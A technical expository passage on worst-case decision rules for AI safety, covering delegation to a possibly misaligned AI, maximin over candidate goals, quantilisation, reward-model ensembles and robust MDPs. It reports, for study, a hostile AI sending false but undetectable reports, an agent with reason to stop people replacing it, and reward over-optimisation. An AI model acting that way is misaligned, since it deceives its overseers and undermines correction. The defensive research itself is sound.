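Probably the most serious practical objection to maximin is that it can fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. The real world is complicated enough that for almost any action, including doing nothing, one can describe a possible world in which it ends in disaster. If the credal set is wide enough to include distributions that give those worlds high probability, every policy has about the same terrible lower expectation.

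If the policies' lower expectations are exactly equal, maximin is indifferent and the agent's choice is arbitrary. If they differ slightly, the agent picks the policy with the least catastrophic worst case and ignores how the policies perform in every world that anyone expects. If one option, such as switching itself off, has a slightly better worst case than the rest, the agent will always take it. This paralysis may be a safe way to fail, but it would make the machine too useless for anyone to pay to build.

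The objection has a good answer when the agent trusts some distribution at least partly. Suppose that it thinks a distribution P is right with weight 1 − ε, and that with the remaining weight ε anything at all could be true. Its credal set contains every mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be any distribution, and the lower expectation is

L(π) = (1 − ε) · E_P[U(π)] + ε · min of U(π, w) over all w in W.

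If every policy could end in the same disaster, the second term is the same for all of them, so the agent ranks policies by their ordinary expected utility under P. With ε = 0.01 and a shared worst case of −100, policies worth 50 and 3 under P have lower expectations of 48.5 and 1.97. The agent therefore prefers the first, even though the worst case is still in the set.

However, this answer requires a distribution P that deserves 99% of the weight, and the argument from missing priors starts from the premise that the agent has no such distribution. The less an agent knows, the stronger the case for abandoning a single prior, but the less useful a maximin rule becomes. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to avoid this problem by putting a prior over hypotheses that are themselves uncertain, so that a far-fetched hypothesis cannot determine the choice alone.

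### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, calculate what lies between pure maximin and pure optimism in a simple case. Here the designer worries about the worst case, and the AI is the source of the uncertainty. The designer must decide who receives a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. For each group of patients, the designer knows only the base rate, the fraction whom treatment would help. An AI could use further data to pick the right patients, but it might be misaligned and pick the wrong ones.

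As safeguards, the designer can fix the fraction of each group that the AI may treat and restrict its data so that no patient's estimated chance of benefiting falls outside chosen limits. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the data are as informative as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and the data are as useful as possible for doing harm. The designer ranks plans by the Hurwicz rule, with weight t on the worst case.

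In this example, the group's base rate is 4/9 and t, the weight on the worst case, is 5/8. If the AI has unrestricted data and treats 4/9 of the group, the best case is that it treats everyone who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. The worst case is that it treats only people who would not benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. The score is 5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9, which is worse than the score of 0 from ignoring the AI and treating nobody. If the designer instead restricts the data so that every patient's estimated chance of benefiting is at least 1/3, and lets the AI treat only 1/6 of the group, the best case falls to 1/6. But the worst case improves to −1/18, because even a hostile AI can't find patients with less than a 1/3 chance of benefiting. The score rises to 1/36, so using the AI is worthwhile.

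Limits on the treatment rate can't achieve this by themselves. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted data, every unit gained in the best case means losing exactly one unit in the worst case, so a designer should ignore the AI if t is above one half and rely on it fully if t is below one half. Restricting the data improves this trade-off, provided the restriction is lopsided. In groups that treatment usually fails to help, the AI should be free to learn who will clearly benefit, but not who will clearly be harmed. In groups that treatment usually helps, the reverse holds.

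The designer should also rely on the AI first where the base rate is closest to one half. The paper's formulas imply the following cut-offs for the three age groups in its example.

| Age group | Base rate | Rely on the AI if t is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | about 0.71 |
| 75+ | 1/10 | about 0.56 |

A designer can therefore be very pessimistic and still get some use out of the AI. But pure maximin (t = 1) excludes the AI from every group, however good the best case is, because the worst case with the AI is never better than the worst case without it. This is a small example of the paralysis objection, which no longer applies to the youngest group once the best case gets slightly more than a tenth of the weight.

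The details of the safeguards matter as much as the weight. In Fudenberg and Liang's 2025 version, the AI reported how the extra data related to the need for treatment, and the designer acted on the report. If 40% of patients need treatment, a hostile AI could pick a subgroup containing 60% of patients and report that two-thirds of them need it, when none do. The report is consistent with the known 40% rate, so the designer cannot detect the lie, treats the whole subgroup and gets a payoff of −0.6. Fixing the treatment rate at 40% in advance, as in the 2026 model, keeps the payoff from falling below −0.4.

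The model leaves out the likelihood that the AI is aligned. The weight t expresses an attitude to risk, and nothing in the model requires a designer to lower it after years of good behaviour by the AI. The model also assumes that the AI is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile, and that Nature always sides with it. Fudenberg and Liang suggest extending the model to allow partial alignment, to treat uncertainty about the AI separately from uncertainty about the data, and to cover repeated decisions from which the designer could learn. In the repeated version, delegating a little early on would have the further benefit of producing evidence about which kind of AI the designer has.

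## Worst-case rules over uncertain goals

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its goal but is uncertain about the world. With an AI, the reverse can easily be true. Its designers may understand its situation well but not know which utility function to give it. They can then give it a set of candidate goals instead of a set of probability distributions, and have it judge each policy by the goal that the policy serves worst.

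### A minimum over candidate goals

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a rule of this kind as a way of limiting an AI's impact. Let V be the set of candidate utility functions, X the outcome, and O the facts that tell the agent which world it is in. The designers first shift every v in V so that shutting down immediately has an expected utility of 0. The agent then follows the rule:

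choose π to maximise the minimum of E[v(X) | O; π] over all v in V.

The shift matters because the minimum compares different utility functions with each other. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices if we subtract 1,000 from its utility function, since every policy loses the same amount. But if we subtract 1,000 from one candidate in V, that candidate will probably have the lowest score whatever the agent does, and the agent will ignore the others. When shutdown is the zero point, the agent can score 0 on every candidate by shutting down, so the policy it selects scores at least 0 on all of them. If the true goal is in V, that policy is at least as good in expectation as shutting down.

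This doesn't settle which units to use. Suppose policy A is worth 4 under v₁ and 1 under v₂, while policy B is worth 2 under both. The agent picks B. If the designers had measured v₂ in units a fifth of the size, A would be worth 4 and 5, B would be worth 2 and 10, and the agent would pick A. The guarantee still holds, because changing units never turns a gain into a loss, but the choice among acceptable policies depends on a scale that someone has to choose.

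If V contains both v and −v, whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. No policy can then have a minimum above 0, so the agent may well shut down. A wide set makes this paralysis more likely, although here the agent at least ends up in a state that its designers chose as the baseline. The designers still have to estimate what that baseline is worth, which may depend on hard questions such as how likely people are to build a good AI later.

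The facts in O are included to prevent trades across possible worlds. For example, a policy might gain 10 for v₁ and lose 5 for v₂ in one world, and do the reverse in a second, equally likely world. Each candidate goal gains 2.5 on average, so an agent that didn't know which world it was in would accept the policy. But we live in only one world, and if it is the first and our goal is v₂, we lose 5.

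### Learning which goal is right

An agent of this kind can learn about its goal without a prior over the candidate goals. It only needs to know how likely each observation would be if a given candidate were correct. In Taylor's example there are two candidate goals, and the agent sees one of two signals before choosing an outcome. The signal points to the correct goal 75% of the time.

| Outcome | Value if v₁ is correct | Value if v₂ is correct |
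|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ (compromise) | 3 | 3 |

Without the signal, maximin selects the compromise, which guarantees 3. Choosing x₁ after the first signal and x₂ after the second has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever goal is correct, so maximin selects that policy when the signal is available. The same holds for any signal that is right more than 60% of the time. Frequentist statistics similarly assesses a procedure by how well it performs under each hypothesis, without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses.

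This conflicts with the reason for including O. The guarantee applies to our world only if the agent knows as much about it as we do, but the more facts O contains, the less a new signal may depend on which goal is correct. If O already accounts for everything that links the signal to our goals, the first signal has the same probability p under both candidates. Following it is then worth 5p under v₁ and 5(1 − p) under v₂, the smaller of which is at most 2.5. The agent therefore goes back to the compromise and learns nothing. Taylor saw no way to avoid this without weakening the guarantee.

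A commenter on the proposal raised a different problem, that one low-scoring candidate could crowd out the others. Taylor replied that the common zero point prevents the crudest version of this, but conceded that one goal may be harder to raise above 0. Suppose the agent has 100 units of resources, and each unit adds 1 to v₁ or 0.01 to v₂. The minimum is highest when the two are equal, so the agent spends about 99 units on v₂ and both goals end up at about 0.99. An even split would have given 50 and 0.5, so the agent gives up about 49 on v₁ to gain about 0.49 on v₂. Commenters suggested a softer minimum, or a rule that starts close to an ordinary sum and approaches maximin as the agent's resources grow.

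The same commenter worried that if the agent foresees people noticing a mistaken candidate goal and building a new AI without it, that goal gives the agent a reason to stop them. Taylor answered that the baseline already includes people building that AI, so the agent won't make things worse for the new AI's goal than they would have been anyway. This works only if the new AI's goal was in V from the start.

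Taylor also tried adding u, the goal the designers think most likely, to the rule. The agent then maximises ε · E[u] plus the minimum over V, where ε is small. If shutting down scores 0 on u as well, no candidate's expected score can fall by more than ε times the expected gain in u. With ε = 0.01, a gain of 100 permits a loss of at most 1. But this doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop when asked. By the time it learns that u was wrong, it may have lowered some candidates' scores, and working to raise them again may then rank above shutting down under the rule.

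### Quantilisation

Listing the candidate goals is hard when the designers don't know what they have left out. Taylor's later proposal, quantilisation, avoids the list by keeping one utility function and assuming that this function omits some harm. The abstract in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a machine that tries to win money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash.

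The designers do need a source of actions that they trust, such as the range of things people do when they perform the same task. Let B(a) be the probability that this base distribution gives to action a, U(a) the utility that the designers wrote down, and c(a) the cost they omitted. They know only that c(a) is never negative and that it averages at most C under the base distribution. Let S(a) be the probability with which the agent chooses a. If the agent never chooses any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, then S(a) ≤ B(a)/q, and

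Σ S(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a) · c(a) ≤ C/q.

So capping how far the agent departs from the base also caps the expected hidden cost, even though nobody knows which actions are costly.

No better bound is possible. Take the action for which the ratio S(a)/B(a) is largest, and suppose that an adversary puts the entire hidden cost there, making it C/B(a) on that action and 0 elsewhere. The average under the base distribution is still C, but the agent's expected cost is C times the largest ratio. The worst-case value of S is therefore

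E_S[U] − C · (largest value of S(a)/B(a)).

For a given cap 1/q, the agent gets the most utility by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to the cap until no probability is left. The result is a q-quantiliser, which samples at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution as ranked by U. Setting q = 1 imitates the base distribution, and ordinary maximisation is the limit as q approaches 0.

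Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 10 under the base distribution, and C = 0.05. The top fraction q then has an average score of 10 − 5q.

| q | Average of U | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | about −40 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1. Optimising a hundred times harder adds less than half a point to the score and exposes the agent to a possible cost of 50. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would do even worse. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions doesn't remove the danger if the agent then picks the action with the highest adjusted score, because the adversary can still put the whole cost on that action.

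The argument depends on the hidden term being a cost, as *When to use quantilization* explains. If the designers also overlooked large benefits, these could conceal large harms in the average. For example, half the actions might have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average would be 0, but the top tenth might contain only harmful actions. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If instead no action can have a hidden cost above some modest limit, the agent may as well take the best action and accept the loss. Quantilisation therefore suits the case described in *Explained simply quantilizers*, where the designers can easily specify a safe policy but know almost nothing about the cost except that it isn't negative.

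*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* points out two further limits. The designers don't know C, so they can't tell how small q can safely be, and if results keep improving as they lower q, they will be tempted to keep lowering it. A quantiliser might also build a maximiser to do its work, if the base distribution includes that action. This is unlikely when only people supply the actions, but more likely in a world with many capable AI systems and the tools to make more.

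Quantilisation is harder to apply to long tasks. If an agent quantilises each of a hundred decisions separately with q = 0.1, it may follow some sequence of actions 10¹⁰⁰ times as often as the base distribution would. To keep that factor down to 10 for the whole sequence, it needs a q of about 0.977 at each step, so it can discard only the worst 2.3% of actions. Kosoy found a better method for finite environments with known dynamics, where states carry hidden penalties that add up. The agent limits how much more often it visits any state than the base policy does, and an algorithm can find the best policy within that limit in polynomial time.

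### Infrafunctions

A quantiliser that really has the goal U and can rewrite itself has a reason to replace itself with a machine that always takes the best action, because a quantiliser randomises and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can't gain by randomising. In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Appel shows that this reason disappears if the agent's goal isn't a single utility function.

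An infrafunction is a closed, convex set F of utility functions that the agent evaluates by its worst member:

score of S = minimum of E_S[f] over all f in F.

It is the counterpart, for goals, of the infradistribution, which does the same for beliefs. The score is concave, meaning that a mixture of two plans never scores below the average of their scores. The mixture can score higher, for the same reason that a coin flip helped in the urn with unknown colours. Appel also proves the converse, that every concave way of scoring random plans is a worst case over some set of utility functions, provided it meets a technical continuity condition. So an agent designed to prefer mixtures for their own sake is implicitly guarding against errors in its goal if its scoring rule is concave.

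Quantilisation corresponds to one such set. It contains every utility function V whose absolute difference from U averages at most C under the base distribution. Using the absolute difference stops hidden benefits from concealing harms. Appel generalises this by limiting the size of the error in a different way:

(average of |U(a) − V(a)|^p under B)^(1/p) ≤ C, for some p of at least 1.

The optimal plan then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

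B(a) · max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p − 1),

where b is a threshold that depends on C. As p approaches 1, the second factor becomes 1 for every action above the threshold and 0 for those below it, which gives a quantiliser. With p = 2, an action that exceeds the threshold by three times as much gets three times the weight, relative to the base. As p grows without limit, the agent simply takes the best action that the base distribution might produce. A larger p means that the error can't be so heavily concentrated on a few actions, and the agent can optimise harder because there is less reason to spread its choices out.

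To stay consistent over time, the agent has to remember how well each candidate goal would have done had events gone differently. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. If it lands tails, the agent has no choice, and the outcome scores 10 on f₁ and 0 on f₂. If it lands heads, the agent can choose between an outcome that scores 4 on both goals and one that scores 0 on f₁ and 6 on f₂. If the agent considered only heads, it would choose the first. But over the whole plan, the first choice has an expected score of 7 on f₁ and 2 on f₂, while the second has 5 and 3, so the second has the better worst case. Appel's update scales each goal by the probability of the observed history and adds a constant for the goal's expected score from the other branches. Appel proves that, judged from the start, no other goal would serve the agent better after an observation. The drawback is that the agent must know what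 it would have done in situations that never arose.

Commenters on the post doubted that this solves the practical problem. One argued that most of the difficulty is in obtaining the bound C. If the base distribution makes it easy to create a powerful optimiser, much of the distribution's top fraction may be plans to do so, and then the bound is probably false. It is also unclear how anyone could measure the average hidden cost of a supposedly safe policy without running it many times and seeing its worst behaviour. If the agent evaluates whole histories of the world, it may try to stop people from doing anything unfamiliar, because its worst case is bad in any situation it lacks knowledge about.

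Infrafunctions also include less pessimistic rules than the minimum, such as the geometric mean of several non-negative utility functions, although Appel doesn't know which set of functions it corresponds to. In the example with 100 units of resources, the geometric mean is highest when the agent spends 50 on each goal, even if we change the units of either. This avoids both the crowding out and the dependence on scale, but it no longer guarantees the best possible result for the goal that fares worst.

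### Ensembles of reward models

Developers face a version of this problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. As with best-of-N sampling, too much of this training can lower the true quality of the responses, which is called over-optimisation. One proposed remedy is again to use the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, treating each one as a candidate goal.

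Researchers often test this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They train smaller reward models on its judgements, train the language model using those smaller models, and score the results with the gold model.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares several methods in this way. The gold model had 8 billion parameters, the language model had 7 billion, and the reward models came in three sizes from 774 million to 2.7 billion. One method took the lowest score from four reward models but did not reliably prevent over-optimisation. The paper's explanation is that the models all overrate the same unfamiliar responses. A reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons on responses built from tokens (pieces of text) that its training data supported, but in 58.1% on responses with unsupported tokens,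 which is not much better than guessing. Training made responses with unsupported tokens more common.

The paper's own method assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token. This is also a worst-case rule, but it penalizes anything unfamiliar, even when the reward models agree. With this method, the gold score rose throughout training at all three sizes and finished higher than with any other method.

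Repeating the whole RLHF process may help more than taking the lowest score from several reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 instructions each time. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the language model 410 million, and most configurations had eight runs. The researchers tried using the earlier rounds by training the newest reward model on all the data so far, by averaging the scores of the successive reward models, or by taking the lowest of those scores.

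Pooling the data worked best. Averaging the scores brought no significant gain over using the newest reward model alone. Taking the minimum did much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, and by the fourth round it nearly matched pooling the data. Every method still led to some over-optimisation after four rounds. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero as the language model moved away from its starting point, whereas in the fourth round the methods of combining data and reward models kept it positive. The improvement therefore seems to come more from fresh data about the model's current behaviour than from the pessimistic rule.

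The way developers train an ensemble's members partly determines how many errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained models may still agree on the responses that optimisation finds.

The members' scores must also be comparable, so they need a common zero point, as Taylor's candidate goals did. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* derives each member's reward from a separately trained language model. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts that member's average reward over recorded responses to the same prompt. Typical responses therefore score roughly 0 for every member, much as shutting down did for every candidate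 goal.

Another approach considers every reward model close to the developers' own, instead of an ensemble. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the average for its prompt and less likely if it is below. For each response, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move its score to the other side of the average. The method multiplies the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error to guard against. With ε = 1, a response with Δ = 10 keeps 90% of its influence and one with Δ = 1.25 keeps 20%.

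As with the ensemble minimum, each response has its own worst case, but Ono and colleagues do this deliberately. They show that a single adversary for all responses leads to uniform pessimism, which doesn't distinguish reliable scores from fragile ones. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, their method had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by the gold model. It beat an ensemble that penalised disagreement and the method that penalises unsupported tokens. This is the most encouraging of these results for worst-case reasoning, although it again relies on a simulated rater.

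### Groups of raters who want different things

Reward models may also disagree because people do. If most raters like short answers and a few like detailed ones, a single reward model mainly learns the majority's taste. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains one reward model per group and maximises the expected reward of the group that fares worst. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards when an adversary chooses the weights. The set of possible weights plays the same role as a credal set, except that it covers whose preferences count instead of what is true.

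The rule protects a small group only if the developers know what that group wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested this with simulated majorities and minorities. In one task, a language model completed film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and a little about length. In the other, the model solved school mathematics problems, and the minority wanted long, step-by-step explanations. The alternative method, SharedRep-RLHF, also maximises the worst-off group's reward, but its reward models share a layer that learns from everyone's comparisons. The table gives the minority's average score.

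| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy with access to the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so having to estimate what the groups wanted lowered both methods' scores considerably. Sharing data helped most when the minority was small. When the minority's share was 15% or more in the mathematics task, separate reward models did better, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared layer mixed in the majority's preferences.

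These experiments measure how well the finished models serve the minority, but not whether true quality starts to fall as training continues, so they can't show whether maximin over groups reduces over-optimisation. They do show that the rule can fail the people it is meant to protect if it relies on a poor estimate of their goal. The choice of zero point is also a problem here, because comparisons between two responses reveal only the difference between their scores, not whether one group is worse off than another. Developers need some other way to decide that before the minimum is meaningful.

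## Representing the worst case in models with sets of possible worlds

A worst-case rule over goals needs a list of candidate goals, but when the agent is uncertain about the world, its world model has to supply the candidates. An ordinary world model takes a policy and returns one probability distribution over what will happen. For maximin, it has to return a set of distributions for each policy π, and the agent needs a way to find L(π), the lowest expected utility of π across that set. Designers can represent such a set in several ways, which differ mainly in how much freedom they give to nature, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution.

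### Ensembles and probability intervals

The simplest form is a finite ensemble of complete models. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) describes this as a typical construction in machine learning. Several trained predictors each supply a distribution, and the lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any of them gives it. To find L(π), the agent evaluates the policy under every model and keeps the lowest result.

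Adding weighted averages of the models to the set doesn't change the worst case, because an average of expected values is never below the smallest of them. The agent can therefore discard any model that is a weighted average of others. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* stores only the models that remain, which are the corners of its set.

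The weakness of using an ensemble is that the agent's caution depends on the number of models. If the models' errors are independent, the lowest estimate tends to fall as the designers add models, so the agent becomes more pessimistic without any new evidence. This is the optimiser's curse in reverse. If the models share their errors, as reward models often do, adding more has little effect on the lowest estimate.

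A model can also store a lower and an upper probability for each outcome. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) gives the example of a cheap blood test that can't distinguish group A from group B. In a sample of eight people, five have A or B, one has AB and two have O. If we treat these proportions as probabilities, the probabilities of A and B could each be anything from 0 to 5/8. The example also has two treatments, which differ in how well they work for each blood group.

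| Treatment | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

To find the minimum, the agent gives every outcome its lower probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper limits. For the first treatment, the remaining 5/8 goes to A, and the lower expectation is 0.425. For the second, it goes to B, and the lower expectation is again 0.425. The treatments are therefore equal under maximin, but a coin flip between them is better than either. With the coin flip, the average effectiveness is 0.45 for both A and B, so the expected effectiveness is about 0.456 however the five people are divided between the groups.

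The limits stored for different outcomes must be consistent with each other. If A and B each have a probability between 1/8 and 3/8 and O is the only other outcome, then O's probability must be between 2/8 and 6/8. Quaeghebeur's rule is to tighten any wider interval for O to this range, because no distribution that meets the limits on A and B gives O a probability outside it.

Intervals are compact, but they don't record how the probabilities of different outcomes are related. Suppose outcomes a, b, c and d pay 1, 2, 1 and 0. One model divides the probability equally between b and d, and another divides it equally between a and c, so both give an expected payoff of 1. Stored as intervals, these models allow each outcome any probability from 0 to 1/2. The intervals therefore also allow a distribution with half the probability on a and half on d, which matches neither model and reduces the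 lower expectation to 0.5.

Storing the lower probability of every event, instead of only that of each outcome, keeps more of this information, but the standard way to calculate an expectation from those numbers can still be too pessimistic. Chau and colleagues prove that the result is never above the true worst case and is exact for a class of models that includes probability intervals. In the example with four outcomes, the calculation gives 0.5 again, although the true minimum over the two models is 1.

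### Credal sets fitted to data

A more systematic way to get a set from data is to keep every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one does. The relative likelihood of a model h is

Λ(h) = (probability of the data under h) / (probability of the data under the best-fitting model).

The designer chooses a threshold α and keeps every model with Λ(h) ≥ α. Setting α = 1 keeps only the best-fitting model, and as α approaches 0 the set grows to include every model.

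Suppose a coin lands heads in 8 of 10 tosses. With α = 0.1, the set contains every probability of heads from about 0.47 to 0.97. If it lands heads in 800 of 1,000 tosses, the set runs only from about 0.77 to 0.83. So the amount of evidence determines how pessimistic the agent is, which isn't true of an ensemble. For a single unknown probability and a large sample, α = 0.1 corresponds to a confidence level of about 97%.

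It is infeasible to search every setting of a neural network's parameters for the most pessimistic plausible one. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, solve a smaller problem for each input. They use the network's internal representation to find similar training examples, and weight each example by its similarity. If e is the total weight and p̂ gives the weighted proportion of each class, the set starts from all distributions p for which

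KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e.

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p̂. Löhr and colleagues store the lowest and highest probability that these distributions give each class, and use the resulting intervals as the credal set. An unfamiliar input has few similar examples, so e is small and the set is large. The method needs one pass through the network, whereas an ensemble needs one per member.

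Löhr and colleagues use a decision rule that picks the prediction with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set. Because the aim is to prevent severe losses, the rule counts only the part of each loss above a threshold. In tests on classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning, they found that the method avoided catastrophic decisions while lowering average performance only slightly.

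The method depends on the network's own measure of similarity. If the network represents an unfamiliar input as if it were familiar, there will appear to be plenty of evidence and the set will be too small. The confidence level is also least reliable for unfamiliar inputs, because it assumes a large sample.

### Programs with choices left to an adversary

A world model can also be a program, such as a simulator that tosses virtual coins. To express Knightian uncertainty, the programmer adds branches where an adversary decides which way the program goes. Computer scientists call this demonic choice. The agent stores only the program, and each way the adversary could make its decisions produces one distribution. To find the worst case, the agent works backwards from the program's possible endings, taking an average at each coin toss and a minimum at each adversarial branch.

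The order of the random and adversarial branches can change the worst case. Suppose a program includes a fair coin toss and a branch in which the adversary names a side, and it pays the agent 1 if the two differ. If the toss comes first, the adversary can always name the side that came up, so the worst case is 0. If the adversary goes first, the expected payoff is 1/2 whichever side it names. A programmer who puts the adversary's branch too late therefore gives the adversary information it shouldn't have. The programmer could instead hide the coin from the adversary, but the adversary would then have to name the same side after heads as after tails, so the agent could no longer take the minimum separately for each outcome.

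Programs may also fail to finish. If a program stops with probability 0.9, the probabilities of its outcomes add up to 0.9. When no utility is negative, the agent can treat the missing 0.1 as worth 0, the lowest value it could have. A more practical problem is that the number of paths can double at every branch. Working backwards is fast only if many paths lead to the same situation, which the agent then needs to evaluate only once.

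### Robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), many paths do lead to the same situation. An MDP has a set of states, which we can take to be finite. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and receives the reward r(s, a, s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with rewards t periods ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1:

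R(π, P) = E[Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], summed over all periods t.

A robust MDP replaces P with a set K of possible transition functions:

choose π to maximise the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in K.

Grand-Clément (2026) suggests in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that designers build K from confidence intervals around observed transition frequencies. If their procedure has a 95% chance of producing a set that contains the true P, then there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen policy's true value is at least as high as the calculated worst case.

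Suppose first that nature can choose separately for every state and action, and let K(s, a) be the distributions over next states that it can choose from. The worst-case value v(s) of starting in state s and acting well then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in K(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)], summed over next states s′.

The agent evaluates each action under the distribution that makes the immediate reward plus the discounted future value as low as possible, then takes the action with the highest minimum. To solve the equation, the agent starts with any guess for v, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as its next guess, and repeats. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

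For example, a machine may be working or broken. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. Running a working machine fast earns 10 per period, but it then breaks with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. Running it slowly earns 6, and it breaks with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9. Nature always chooses 0.3 for the fast setting, because a broken machine is worth less than a working one. If v is the value of a working machine, the equation is

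v = max(10 + 0.9 × 0.7 × v, 6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v).

Starting from v = 0, each round gives the worst-case value with one more period to go.

| Periods left | Run fast now | Run slowly now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | fast |
| 2 | 16.3 | 14.1 | fast |
| 3 | 20.3 | 19.2 | fast |
| 4 | 22.8 | 22.4 | fast |
| 5 | 24.3 | 24.4 | slow |
| No limit | 29.9 | 31.6 | slow |

With no time limit, the maximin agent runs the machine slowly and guarantees an expected total of 31.6. An agent that used the midpoint of the interval, 0.2, would run it fast and expect 35.7. The maximin agent chooses the slow setting whenever the upper limit on the fast setting's risk is above about 0.24.

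### Letting nature choose separately in each state

The equation works because of a property called rectangularity. K is s-rectangular if nature can choose the transition probabilities in each state without restricting its choices in other states. It is sa-rectangular if nature can also choose separately for each action. The property is named after the rectangle, in which any permitted horizontal coordinate can go with any permitted vertical one.

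Rectangularity makes planning tractable because it turns nature's problem into an ordinary MDP. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature moves through the same states, its actions are the transition probabilities it can choose, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Nature's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in others, so a planner can compute the worst case state by state, using the same methods that solve any other MDP.

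Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every case. Grand-Clément's proof uses a network of points joined by one-way links. The agent gets a reward whenever it is at the starting point, so nature minimizes the reward by delaying the agent's return. Under the problem's rules, the average time between visits to the start cannot exceed the number of points in the network. Nature can make every return take that long only if some route visits every point exactly once before returning to the start. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether such a route exists, and determining that is a well-known NP-hard problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard for general sets.

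Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed, convex K, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if K is s-rectangular. A different Bellman equation of this form therefore wouldn't remove the restriction.

But rectangularity can make nature stronger than the designer's actual uncertainty justifies. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 in every period forever. It can choose between two actions. The first gets it there with probability p. The second gets it there with probability 1 − p and earns a bonus of 1 if it succeeds. The agent knows nothing about p, and the discount factor is 0.5.

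If one value of p governs both actions, any change in p that makes one worse makes the other better. The agent can guarantee an expected total of about 0.85 by choosing the first action with probability √3 − 1 (about 0.73). If nature can choose p separately for each action, it makes both fail every time, and the guarantee is 0. An s-rectangular set keeps the link between the two actions, so the agent may need to randomise, and it must solve a small game in each state instead of comparing one number per action. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which s-rectangular sets are less pessimistic but harder to work with.

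Connections between states can matter just as much. Suppose an agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and acts once. In A, its best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In B it can take 0, or accept a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1. If the same unknown p applies in both states, accepting the gamble half the time gives

½ · (1 − p) + ½ · ½ · (2p − 1) = ¼,

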